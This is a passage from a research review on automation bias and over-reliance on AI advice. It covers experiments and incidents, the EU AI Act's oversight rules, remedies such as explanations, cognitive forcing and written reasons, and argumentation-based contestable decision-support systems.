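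A 2025 survey of 666 people in the UK by Michael Gerlich, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite as evidence that dependence on AI may erode skills, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This does not establish that AI use lowered their scores, because people also differ in age and education, and those who find hard thinking unpleasant may use AI more. Surveys of workers are good evidence that many experience AI as reducing effort. But reducing effort is partly the purpose of the tool, and a survey cannot show whether the effort they saved was needed.

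### When something goes wrong

Incident reports describe real harm, often in detail, but they cover cases that came to light because they went badly. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and counted a case as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The yearly number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share of all reported incidents showed no comparable rise. Wider use of AI and closer press attention could explain the increase. The database also omits cases in which someone accepted an AI's output unchecked and it was right. Rosbach and colleagues knew about every case in their laboratory study, so they could report that pathologists gave up a correct estimate in 7 percent of them. A comparable rate cannot be calculated for hospitals or police forces because nobody has the total number of cases.

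*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, *New York Times*, 2020) describes one of the best-documented cases in public administration, a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Face recognition software matched a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop to the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The match report stated in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest. The police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. They arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

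The contractor who formally confirmed the software's suggestion had not witnessed the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video. The software had already picked out a face that resembled the man in the video, so choosing that face from the photos mostly repeated the same comparison. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a match alone, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one. A clear warning and a human check both failed in this case, but one case cannot establish how often that happens.

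Far less is known about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, says that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

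The three alleged causes have different implications. If the military's records were out of date, planners without any AI could have chosen the same target. If officers had a specific warning about the building and followed the system's recommendation anyway, that would be what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. Investigators would need to establish what the system displayed, who received which warning, and how much time they had to check before deciding between these accounts. The strike is a reason to investigate over-reliance in targeting, but it is not an established example until those facts are public.

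### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal attempt to counter automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over ..." on the output. The article calls this tendency automation bias.

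The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

There is little evidence that knowing about over-reliance is enough to prevent it. Pilots in the simulated flights and Skitka's students followed false alerts despite reminders and warnings from the experimenters. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. In Detroit, police relied on a match despite the warning printed on the report.

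These findings do not prove that warnings are useless, because researchers in the experiments with pilots and students warned everyone who had the aid, leaving no unwarned group for comparison. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2023 paper by Kunar and Watson, which reported that people detected cancers better when the researchers presented the detection software as fallible. Jones and colleagues also found that students relied much less on a bad adviser once they learned of its specific mistakes. Knowing only that people tend to over-rely on advice does not help a doctor decide which recommendations to doubt.

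Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Adding a second person does not always help, and in Skitka's experiment an extra crew member did not reduce errors. Checking separately may matter more than the number of people. In the breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, the radiologist's assessment and the AI's were made independently, so neither could influence the other. Two officers who both start from the software's match lack that independence.

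Workplace pressures can also undermine what the law requires. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem safer. Even a doctor who is fully aware of automation bias can have good reason to go along with the AI. Article 14 gives overseers the power to disregard the output, but that power has little effect if using it carries a personal risk that accepting the output does not.

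## Explanations, deciding first and other simpler remedies

An argumentative interface takes effort to build and time to use, so it has to do better than simpler changes to a recommender interface. The simplest is to add an explanation to the advice. Other designs make people wait, commit to an answer or write down a reason before they can accept the advice, and one never shows them the advice.

### Explanations

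Early tests were discouraging for the idea that showing people why an AI gave its answer would help them spot bad reasoning and reject the advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when human experts had written the explanations. One interpretation is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

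Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain from it. A simplified version of the idea assumes that checking catches every error. It is then worth checking an answer if:

effort of checking < (chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer)

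If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and a right answer earns 10 cents, checking is worth at most 2 cents on average. People can check by examining the explanation or by doing the task themselves, and they will choose whichever is easier. An explanation therefore makes no difference if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list means estimating every ingredient and adding them up, which is no easier than estimating the whole meal. The same reasoning implies that people will check less as the AI improves.

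Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a right answer paid more. Explanations can therefore reduce over-reliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can verify a route by following it. When software lists the features behind a cancer prediction, the doctor learns what the prediction was based on but still has to determine whether the patient has cancer.

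Two experiments from 2026 used explanations of this less conclusive kind. In one, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than 15,000 dollars. The AI was right half the time, and about half the participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answers more often, and the association was about equally strong for right and wrong answers.

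These results don't establish that the explanations caused over-reliance. The study randomly assigned who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of just 0.105 with switching to wrong answers, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the outcome also gave up more right answers. This may be because people check less when they feel the AI shares the blame, but participants answered the question about responsibility after the task, so they may have been making sense of what they had already done.

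In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

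The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Participants used wrong verdicts 39 percent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36 percent with neither. They used correct verdicts between 71 and 76 percent of the time. They said they had relied on the evidence in 68 percent of decisions, more than on anything else on the screen.

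Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show whether access to evidence reduces over-reliance. It does suggest that some people read explanations instead of the documents. Among people who got no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. The documents were one click away, which probably also encouraged people to open them, as the cost-benefit account would predict. Of all participants, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources only 10 to 28 percent of the time.

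*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. Explanations that listed influential features did not differ significantly from those that gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the small average gain may be too high.

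Haag's analysis measured task performance rather than over-reliance, and accurate advice can improve people's performance without making them any better at noticing its mistakes.

### Waiting, asking and deciding first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first plausible diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. The AI's advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

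The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. In another, participants made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. All three showed the same explanation with the advice. The results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the table combines them. It also combines two designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately. All figures are percentages.

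| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it in choosing what to remove | – | 64 | 48 |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| All meals: also chose the best replacement | 17 | 35 | 33 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance when people chose what to remove, but people who used it still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

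Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals either, so a loss in accuracy when the AI was right must have roughly cancelled the gain when it was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the share of people who removed the right ingredient fell from about 72 to 67 percent. This small drop was enough to offset the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

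Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their wish to use the system frequently was not significantly lower (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale). The claim rests mainly on a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a system less did better when its advice was wrong. This may be because people who trust an AI less follow it less, whatever the design.

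Forcing may mainly help people who already enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Only people high in this trait improved significantly on the full decision when the AI was wrong, but people high and low in it improved by similar amounts in choosing what to remove.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

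In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had better results with questions about the AI's work. 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first set out a plan. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to answer what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task feel more demanding. Adding the what-if questions brought no clear benefit and may have made things worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so designers who chose by asking users would have picked the less effective exercise. Other systems go further and question users about their own reasoning.

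### Writing down a reason

The most encouraging result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and a language model reviewed it and made eight suggestions. Four were sound, and each of the other four contained a flaw that the researchers had made the model include, such as an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, or an irrelevant source of data. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group could accept all the suggestions at once, as in most commercial writing tools. The other two accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and one of these also had to write a reason for each decision.

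Of the students who judged each suggestion separately, the 65 who gave no reasons accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, while the 64 who gave reasons accepted 41 percent. Students accepted 81 percent of the sound suggestions without giving reasons and 86 percent when giving them, a difference that could be due to chance. If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, 58 percent of decisions were correct without reasons and about 73 percent with them.

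Tao and colleagues required a reason for either choice, but in Beck and colleagues' emissions task, people had to type only when they rejected a figure. The extra typing made them accept more wrong figures. Asking for a justification only from people who override the AI, as some employers do, may therefore increase over-reliance.

The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time for all eight suggestions rose from about 2 minutes to 5, or by about 22 seconds per suggestion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. With half of the suggestions flawed, as in this experiment, giving reasons prevents one bad acceptance in about every 8 suggestions and adds roughly 3 minutes. If only one in ten were flawed and the effect stayed the same, preventing one bad acceptance would take about 42 suggestions and 15 extra minutes,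 which is worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for the wording of an email.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". When they rejected the suggestion with faulty logic, they usually identified the fault, but when a flaw depended on the context, they often said only that the change was unnecessary. The experiment does not show whether the students decided better because they formulated reasons or because they slowed down. Another group that had to spend the same time on each suggestion without writing anything would have helped separate these two explanations.

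### Friction for doctors who read X-rays

Federico Cabitza and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca have tried adding friction to medical image reading. They asked 16 orthopaedic doctors to look for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. The doctors first made their own diagnosis. The software then showed them three similar X-rays from past patients, without giving a diagnosis. Two of these patients had the condition the doctor had just diagnosed, and one did not.

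Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, which was not a significant improvement. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and introducing 5. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the six trainees did. Doctors cannot defer to a diagnosis they never see, but the design may encourage them to keep their own wrong diagnosis, because two of the three examples always matched their first answer. The study had no group that received ordinary AI advice, so it cannot show how many mistakes a direct answer would have corrected.

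In another experiment with 16 orthopaedic doctors, the AI did give a diagnosis. To remind the doctors that the AI could err, the software then showed two similar past cases in which it had given the same diagnosis, once correctly and once wrongly. The doctors changed about 4 percent of their diagnoses afterwards, more often for the worse, though the overall fall in accuracy was not significant. Experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes but rated the extra cases as more useful than less experienced doctors did.

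This reminder showed doctors one past success and one past failure by the AI every time. Because it didn't appear more often when the AI was wrong, seeing it gave them no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. To learn from it when to override the AI, they had to judge which of the two past X-rays looked more like the current one.

### Deciding separately

All of these remedies still rely on people to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hybrid confirmation tree, which avoids this. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and breaks the tie. For a yes/no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI.

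They tested the rule on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy images, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. They paired up answers that people had given without AI, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It lost in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people alone did barely better than chance.

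The rule was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

This pattern comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. People with advice tended to keep their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Under the rule, the second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where only the AI was right, but with the first person in only 47 percent of the cases where only the first person was right. The cases an AI gets wrong are often hard, and the second person frequently makes the same mistake.

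The earlier example of 100 decisions shows what these rates imply. The person and the AI were both right in 62 cases, only the AI was right in 18, and only the person was right in 12:

- with advice: 62 + 0.34 × 18 + 0.80 × 12 = about 78 right answers
- with the rule: 62 + 0.71 × 18 + 0.47 × 12 = about 80 right answers

The rule beats the typical user of advice, but it gives 80 here, the same as following the AI every time. The person in the original example, who handled advice unusually well, got 83. Independent aggregation is therefore mainly a remedy for under-reliance, where people reject too much good advice, and may offer little in workplaces where they already accept too much.

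The comparison also favours the rule because the rule needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, while the people with advice worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the AI's answer hidden. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. Nobody in these data worked under the rule, and people who know they are settling a dispute may judge differently.

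Under this rule, the first person cannot defer to an answer they have not seen, and they keep practising the whole task, which should protect their skill. But the AI and a colleague can outvote them without giving a reason, and they have no chance to point out a fact that the other two missed. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody reviews the decision. A patient who asks why the clinic chose a treatment might hear only that two out of three judges favoured it.

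### How the remedies compare

The table compares each remedy with the comparison group in its own study. The first two results for explanations come from the fact-checking experiment, and the third comes from Haag's analysis.

| Remedy | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right | Overall accuracy | Time or labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No clear change in use of wrong verdicts | No clear change in use of correct verdicts | Small gain over advice alone | Reading the explanation |
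| Cognitive forcing (meals) | Over-reliance down from 64 to 48 percent on the first choice | Slightly less accurate, by a rough calculation | No clear change | 30 seconds per case in the waiting design |
| Written reasons (students) | Flawed suggestions accepted down from 65 to 41 percent | No clear change | Correct decisions up from 58 to about 73 percent | More than double the time |
| Independent aggregation | About 12 points less accurate | About 10 points more accurate | Up 4.45 points | A second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases |

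The studies used different tasks and AIs of different accuracy, so their figures can't be used to rank the remedies. The students, for instance, gained so much overall partly because half of the suggestions they received were flawed. Still, written reasons are the only remedy in the table that clearly reduced acceptance of bad advice with no sign that people rejected more good advice, and a text box costs almost nothing to build.

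Having people write down their reasons is a better benchmark for an argumentative interface than giving them a bare recommendation. If people who argue with an AI make fewer mistakes than people who only see its answer, the improvement might come from spending more time or from having to put a reason into words. To show that the argument itself helps, researchers would need a comparison group that spends as long on each case and writes down its reasons but gets no reply.

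## How an argumentative interface works

Some argumentative interfaces recalculate their advice when the user objects, whereas a text box for reasons only stores what the user writes. A decision is contestable if users can challenge its reasons and have the outcome recomputed. To allow this, software needs a record of which arguments affect which others, and a rule for drawing a conclusion from that record. Both come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI more than three decades old.

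### Graphs of attacks

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung described the simplest kind of argumentation framework, which consists only of arguments and attacks between them. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. For example:

- A: this patient should take drug X.
- B: this patient is allergic to X.
- C: the allergy note belongs to another patient.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. One of Dung's rules, grounded semantics, first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Nothing attacks C, so the rule accepts it. C attacks B, A's only attacker, so the rule also accepts A. If the allergy note turns out to belong to this patient, C is removed, and the rule accepts B instead of A.

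If two experts contradict each other and there are no other arguments, this cautious rule accepts neither. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) settled such conflicts between online sources by letting only the more credible source attack the other. One of its questions was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but according to the article below it, the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. An AI model rated the article's text as more credible than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the text defeated the headline. A language model answered yes when given only the evidence, but no when also given the credibility ratings and the list of accepted sources.

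Such a graph often contains no conflicts to resolve. With ten sources per question, the rule accepted every source for 73 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the dataset.

### Support and strength

A graph that contains only attacks cannot show that two reasons for a treatment are better than one, or that a reason is weak. Later researchers therefore developed quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks, in which arguments can support as well as attack each other. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A rule then combines the base score with the strengths of those attackers and supporters to give the argument's final strength.

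Many recent systems use a rule called DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. For an argument with base score *b*:

- *P* = the product of (1 − strength) over all its attackers
- *Q* = the product of (1 − strength) over all its supporters
- *g* = *P* − *Q*
- strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)*g* if *g* is positive, and *b* + *bg* otherwise

*P* is 1 if there are no attackers, and *Q* is 1 if there are no supporters, so an argument with neither keeps its base score. Strong supporters make *Q* small and *g* positive, which moves the argument's score towards 1, while strong attackers make *P* small and *g* negative, which moves it towards 0. The software scores the outermost arguments first and works inwards to the conclusion.

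The results are not probabilities, although they look like them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies similar graphs to AI-written descriptions of data, calls its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". DF-QuAD also treats every argument as a separate reason, so an AI could sway the result by repeating itself. One supporter with a strength of 0.6 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.8, but listing the same reason three times in different words raises it to 0.97.

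### One objection, several results

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that recommends prescribing drug X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y (A1) and X treats Y effectively (A2). A doctor then attacks A2 by adding that the patient has a contraindication (A3). According to the paper, which gives no numbers, this could change the conclusion to avoiding X.

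Suppose "prescribe X" has a base score of 0.5, A1 has 0.6, A2 has 0.8 and A3 has 0.9, and the software recommends the drug if the final strength is above 0.5. Before the doctor objects, *P* is 1 and *Q* is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so *g* is 0.92:

strength of "prescribe X" = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96

When the contraindication attacks A2, A2 almost disappears:

strength of A2 = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08

For the conclusion, *Q* is now 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368 and *g* is 0.632:

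strength of "prescribe X" = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.816

The software still firmly recommends drug X because A1 has not been challenged. But A1 shows only that the patient has condition Y, which is a reason to prescribe X only if X treats Y. The graph counts A1 and A2 as independent reasons, although neither supports prescribing X without the other.

The recommendation changes only if the contraindication also attacks the conclusion. Then *P* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.1 − 0.368 = −0.268:

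strength of "prescribe X" = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.268 = 0.366

The choice of rule matters too. A common alternative, quadratic energy, adds strengths instead of multiplying. It sets *g* to the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers', and moves the argument up or down by a fraction *g*²/(1 + *g*²) of the available distance. The two rules give these strengths for "prescribe X":

| What the contraindication attacks | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
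|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no objection) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| A2 only | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| The conclusion only | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| A2 and the conclusion | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Under quadratic energy, the contraindication never reverses the recommendation.

An attack on the conclusion alone makes the most medical sense, because a contraindication makes a drug dangerous rather than ineffective. DF-QuAD then gives 0.51, still just high enough to recommend the drug. Even if the contraindication had a strength of 1, the conclusion would fall only to 0.46. Both rules weigh the danger against the benefits, which is reasonable for a mild side effect but not for a drug that might kill the patient. In Dung's kind of graph, the same attack would defeat the recommendation outright. A designer who uses numerical strengths would have to separately handle objections that should rule out a drug whatever its benefits.

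Graphs can also compare several options. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) sketch a graph in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. When every argument starts with a score of 0.5, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. The researchers want such rankings to follow certain principles, such as that new evidence for an option should never lower its rank, which widely used rules guarantee. They also want rankings to stay stable when scores change slightly, but it is unclear whether any existing rule ensures this.

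### What a user can change

The doctor could adjust the existing arguments instead of adding a new one. But if the contraindication attacks only A2, no change to the scores of A1, A2 or A3 can bring "prescribe X" below 0.5. Supporting arguments can only raise a conclusion above its base score, so weakening them can at most return it to that score.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for loop-free graphs in which each attack or support also has a weight for how much one argument matters to another. The arguments, their base scores and the connections between them set the lowest and highest strengths a user can reach by changing weights, and the user can reach every value in between. In the medical case, the range is 0.5 to 0.96 if the contraindication attacks only A2, and 0.05 to 0.96 if it also attacks the conclusion.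 Whoever draws the graph therefore decides in advance which conclusions a user can reach by changing the weights.

In one of the paper's examples, a system rates a film at 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. A rough calculation from the published strengths suggests that no choice of weights can bring the rating below about 0.78, because the arguments that feed into it are all weak. To lower it further, the user would have to change the film's own base score or add a new criticism.

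When the desired strength is attainable, an algorithm in the same paper can find weights that produce it. The researchers tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs of the kind used for recommendations, and it succeeded every time, typically in a fraction of a second. This suits film recommendations, where the weights represent the user's tastes. But for a diagnosis, it would let a doctor pick the conclusion first and have the software adjust the importance of the reasons to fit.

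Deleting an argument usually changes the conclusion more than adjusting it does. Before the doctor's objection, lowering A2 from 0.8 to 0.7 moves the conclusion from 0.96 to 0.94, while deleting A2 moves it to 0.80. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* makes the same point about its own rule and calls rejecting an argument "a strong review action".

### Language models that write the arguments

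For a long time, experts had to build these graphs by hand. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave the job to language models. Their method, Argumentative LLMs, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those.
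2. In separate prompts, the model states how confident it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that each argument makes a compelling case. These figures become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The third step involves no language model, so the same graph always gives the same verdict.

One example tested the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model called it false both when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step. With the argument method, it wrote a supporting argument that the works had been controversial (0.85) and an attacking argument that precise historical records were lacking (0.70). The claim's final score was 0.75, so the system called it true.

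The two arguments contributed little to the claim's final score of 0.75. They would raise a neutral starting score of 0.5 only to 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.7. In this version of the method, the starting score is the model's own confidence in the claim, for which it gives no argument.

Users can contest a verdict by changing a base score or adding an argument. In another example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, changed the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and adding or strengthening one on the other side never raises it. An ordinary chatbot offers no such guarantee, so its answer might stay the same after a good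 objection or change after a bad one.

The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, and the change can be zero. If one attacker has a strength of 1, *P* is 0 and the user can delete all the other attackers without any effect. A user's mistaken edit also affects the result in the same way as a correct one.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. A user enters a yes/no question, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and sees a tree of boxes joined by green lines for support and red lines for attack. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also upload documents for the model to use and choose between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third rule. Dejl and colleagues limit the generated tree to two layers to avoid overloading people, but they allow up to four supporters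 and four attackers per argument, so the largest generated tree has 73 boxes.

Because the graph is a tree, each argument can attack or support only one other node. A doctor who wanted the contraindication to attack both A2 and the conclusion would have to enter it twice. Instead of placing an objection in the graph themselves, users can type it into a chat window, and the software determines which argument it attacks or supports. In the medical case, that placement could determine whether the result is 0.82 or 0.51.

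### Corrections that carry over

Edits in ArgLLM-App affect only the question at hand, so a doctor who corrects a mistake for one patient may see the same mistake with the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, March 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that keeps corrections. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general graph for each treatment. It attaches conditions to the arguments, so one argument might apply only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient is very frail. For each new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from the case description, the software removes arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

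The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and nine possible treatments. The correct recommendations came from rules that an oncologist had helped write and reviewed. One version of the system matched them in 80 percent of cases. The researchers then looked at one patient for whom it had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a drug that was more suitable. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and reworded the descriptions of two patient characteristics so that the model would identify when a tumour's location rules out surgery. After these changes, the match rate across all 360 patients rose to 88 percent.

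The result is promising, but it comes from one case that the researchers chose and corrected themselves. The same language model also matched 88 percent when asked to score each treatment directly, so the correction only brought ArgEval level with it. The scoring was also lenient, because a strength just below 0.5 counted as a match for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". The researchers had lowered the strength of high-dose radiotherapy to just below 0.5. Other versions of ArgEval matched between 44 and 88 percent, depending on the language model and settings.

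A wrong correction also carries over to later patients. If a doctor weakens a valid warning because it seems irrelevant to one patient, the warning will be weaker whenever it applies to someone else. A hospital would therefore have to decide who may edit the general graphs and who reviews the edits.

### Arguing in turns

Few people will want to inspect a tree of boxes for every decision. A dialogue can present the same material one piece at a time, in answer to the user's questions. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) describes a game in which players use a person's music preferences to guess whether that person is introverted, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's replies follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument. It first makes a claim, such as that the person is introverted. If the player asks why, it gives the data, a fact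 about the person such as a liking for high-energy music. If the player doesn't see the connection, it gives the warrant, the general rule behind the inference. Here, the rule is that people who like such music are statistically more likely to be introverted.

The warrant gives the player something specific to reject. A player might doubt that the generalisation is true, or accept it but know that this person's taste in high-energy music is unusual. A list of the features that influenced a prediction does not allow this, because it leaves out the rule that connects a feature to the conclusion.

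Berman's chatbot can state its warrants accurately because its predictions come from a simple formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. If high-energy music counts towards introversion in the formula, it does so for everyone. A neural network may combine features in ways that no general statement describes. A language model can always write a plausible warrant, but its answer may not have depended on that warrant.

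The same formula also identifies the features that count against a claim, but in Berman's sample dialogue the chatbot mentions only those that favour it. Berman acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that this kind of argument helps people make better decisions. Researchers have since tested other forms of dialogue with users.

A dialogue also needs a protocol that specifies who may speak, what kinds of reply are allowed and when the exchange ends. When the result is recomputed after every turn, it can depend heavily on when the exchange ends. In the medical case, four new objections to the conclusion, each with a strength of 0.5, would lower "prescribe X" from 0.96 to 0.49. The AI could then add more supporting arguments and reverse the result again. Without a limit, or a test of whether an argument adds anything new, the outcome may depend on who keeps going longest.

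### "With us, not for us"

Vasileiou, Rago, Francesca Toni and William Yeoh combine these ideas into a research programme for AI agents that "reason with us, not for us". They think a decision-support system should produce an argument that people can inspect and revise, and that the decision should follow from that argument. In the architecture they propose, a language model generates arguments and a separate program computes which ones hold. Every argument links to the passage it came from, so that users can spot invented claims. When a user changes anything, the program recomputes the whole graph.

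Under the programme, people set the goals, decide which risks are acceptable and supply facts about the case. The AI gathers evidence, connects it to possible conclusions and points out options that people might overlook. If a doctor objects that a patient's genetic profile makes a drug interaction less dangerous, the AI should revise its recommendation. In peer review, an AI could map how a paper's claims depend on its evidence, and reviewers could challenge individual steps.

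The architecture would give professionals what they need to justify a decision by the facts of the case, but it does not ensure that they use it. A user could read the final number and ignore the graph, and the system would then work just like a recommender.

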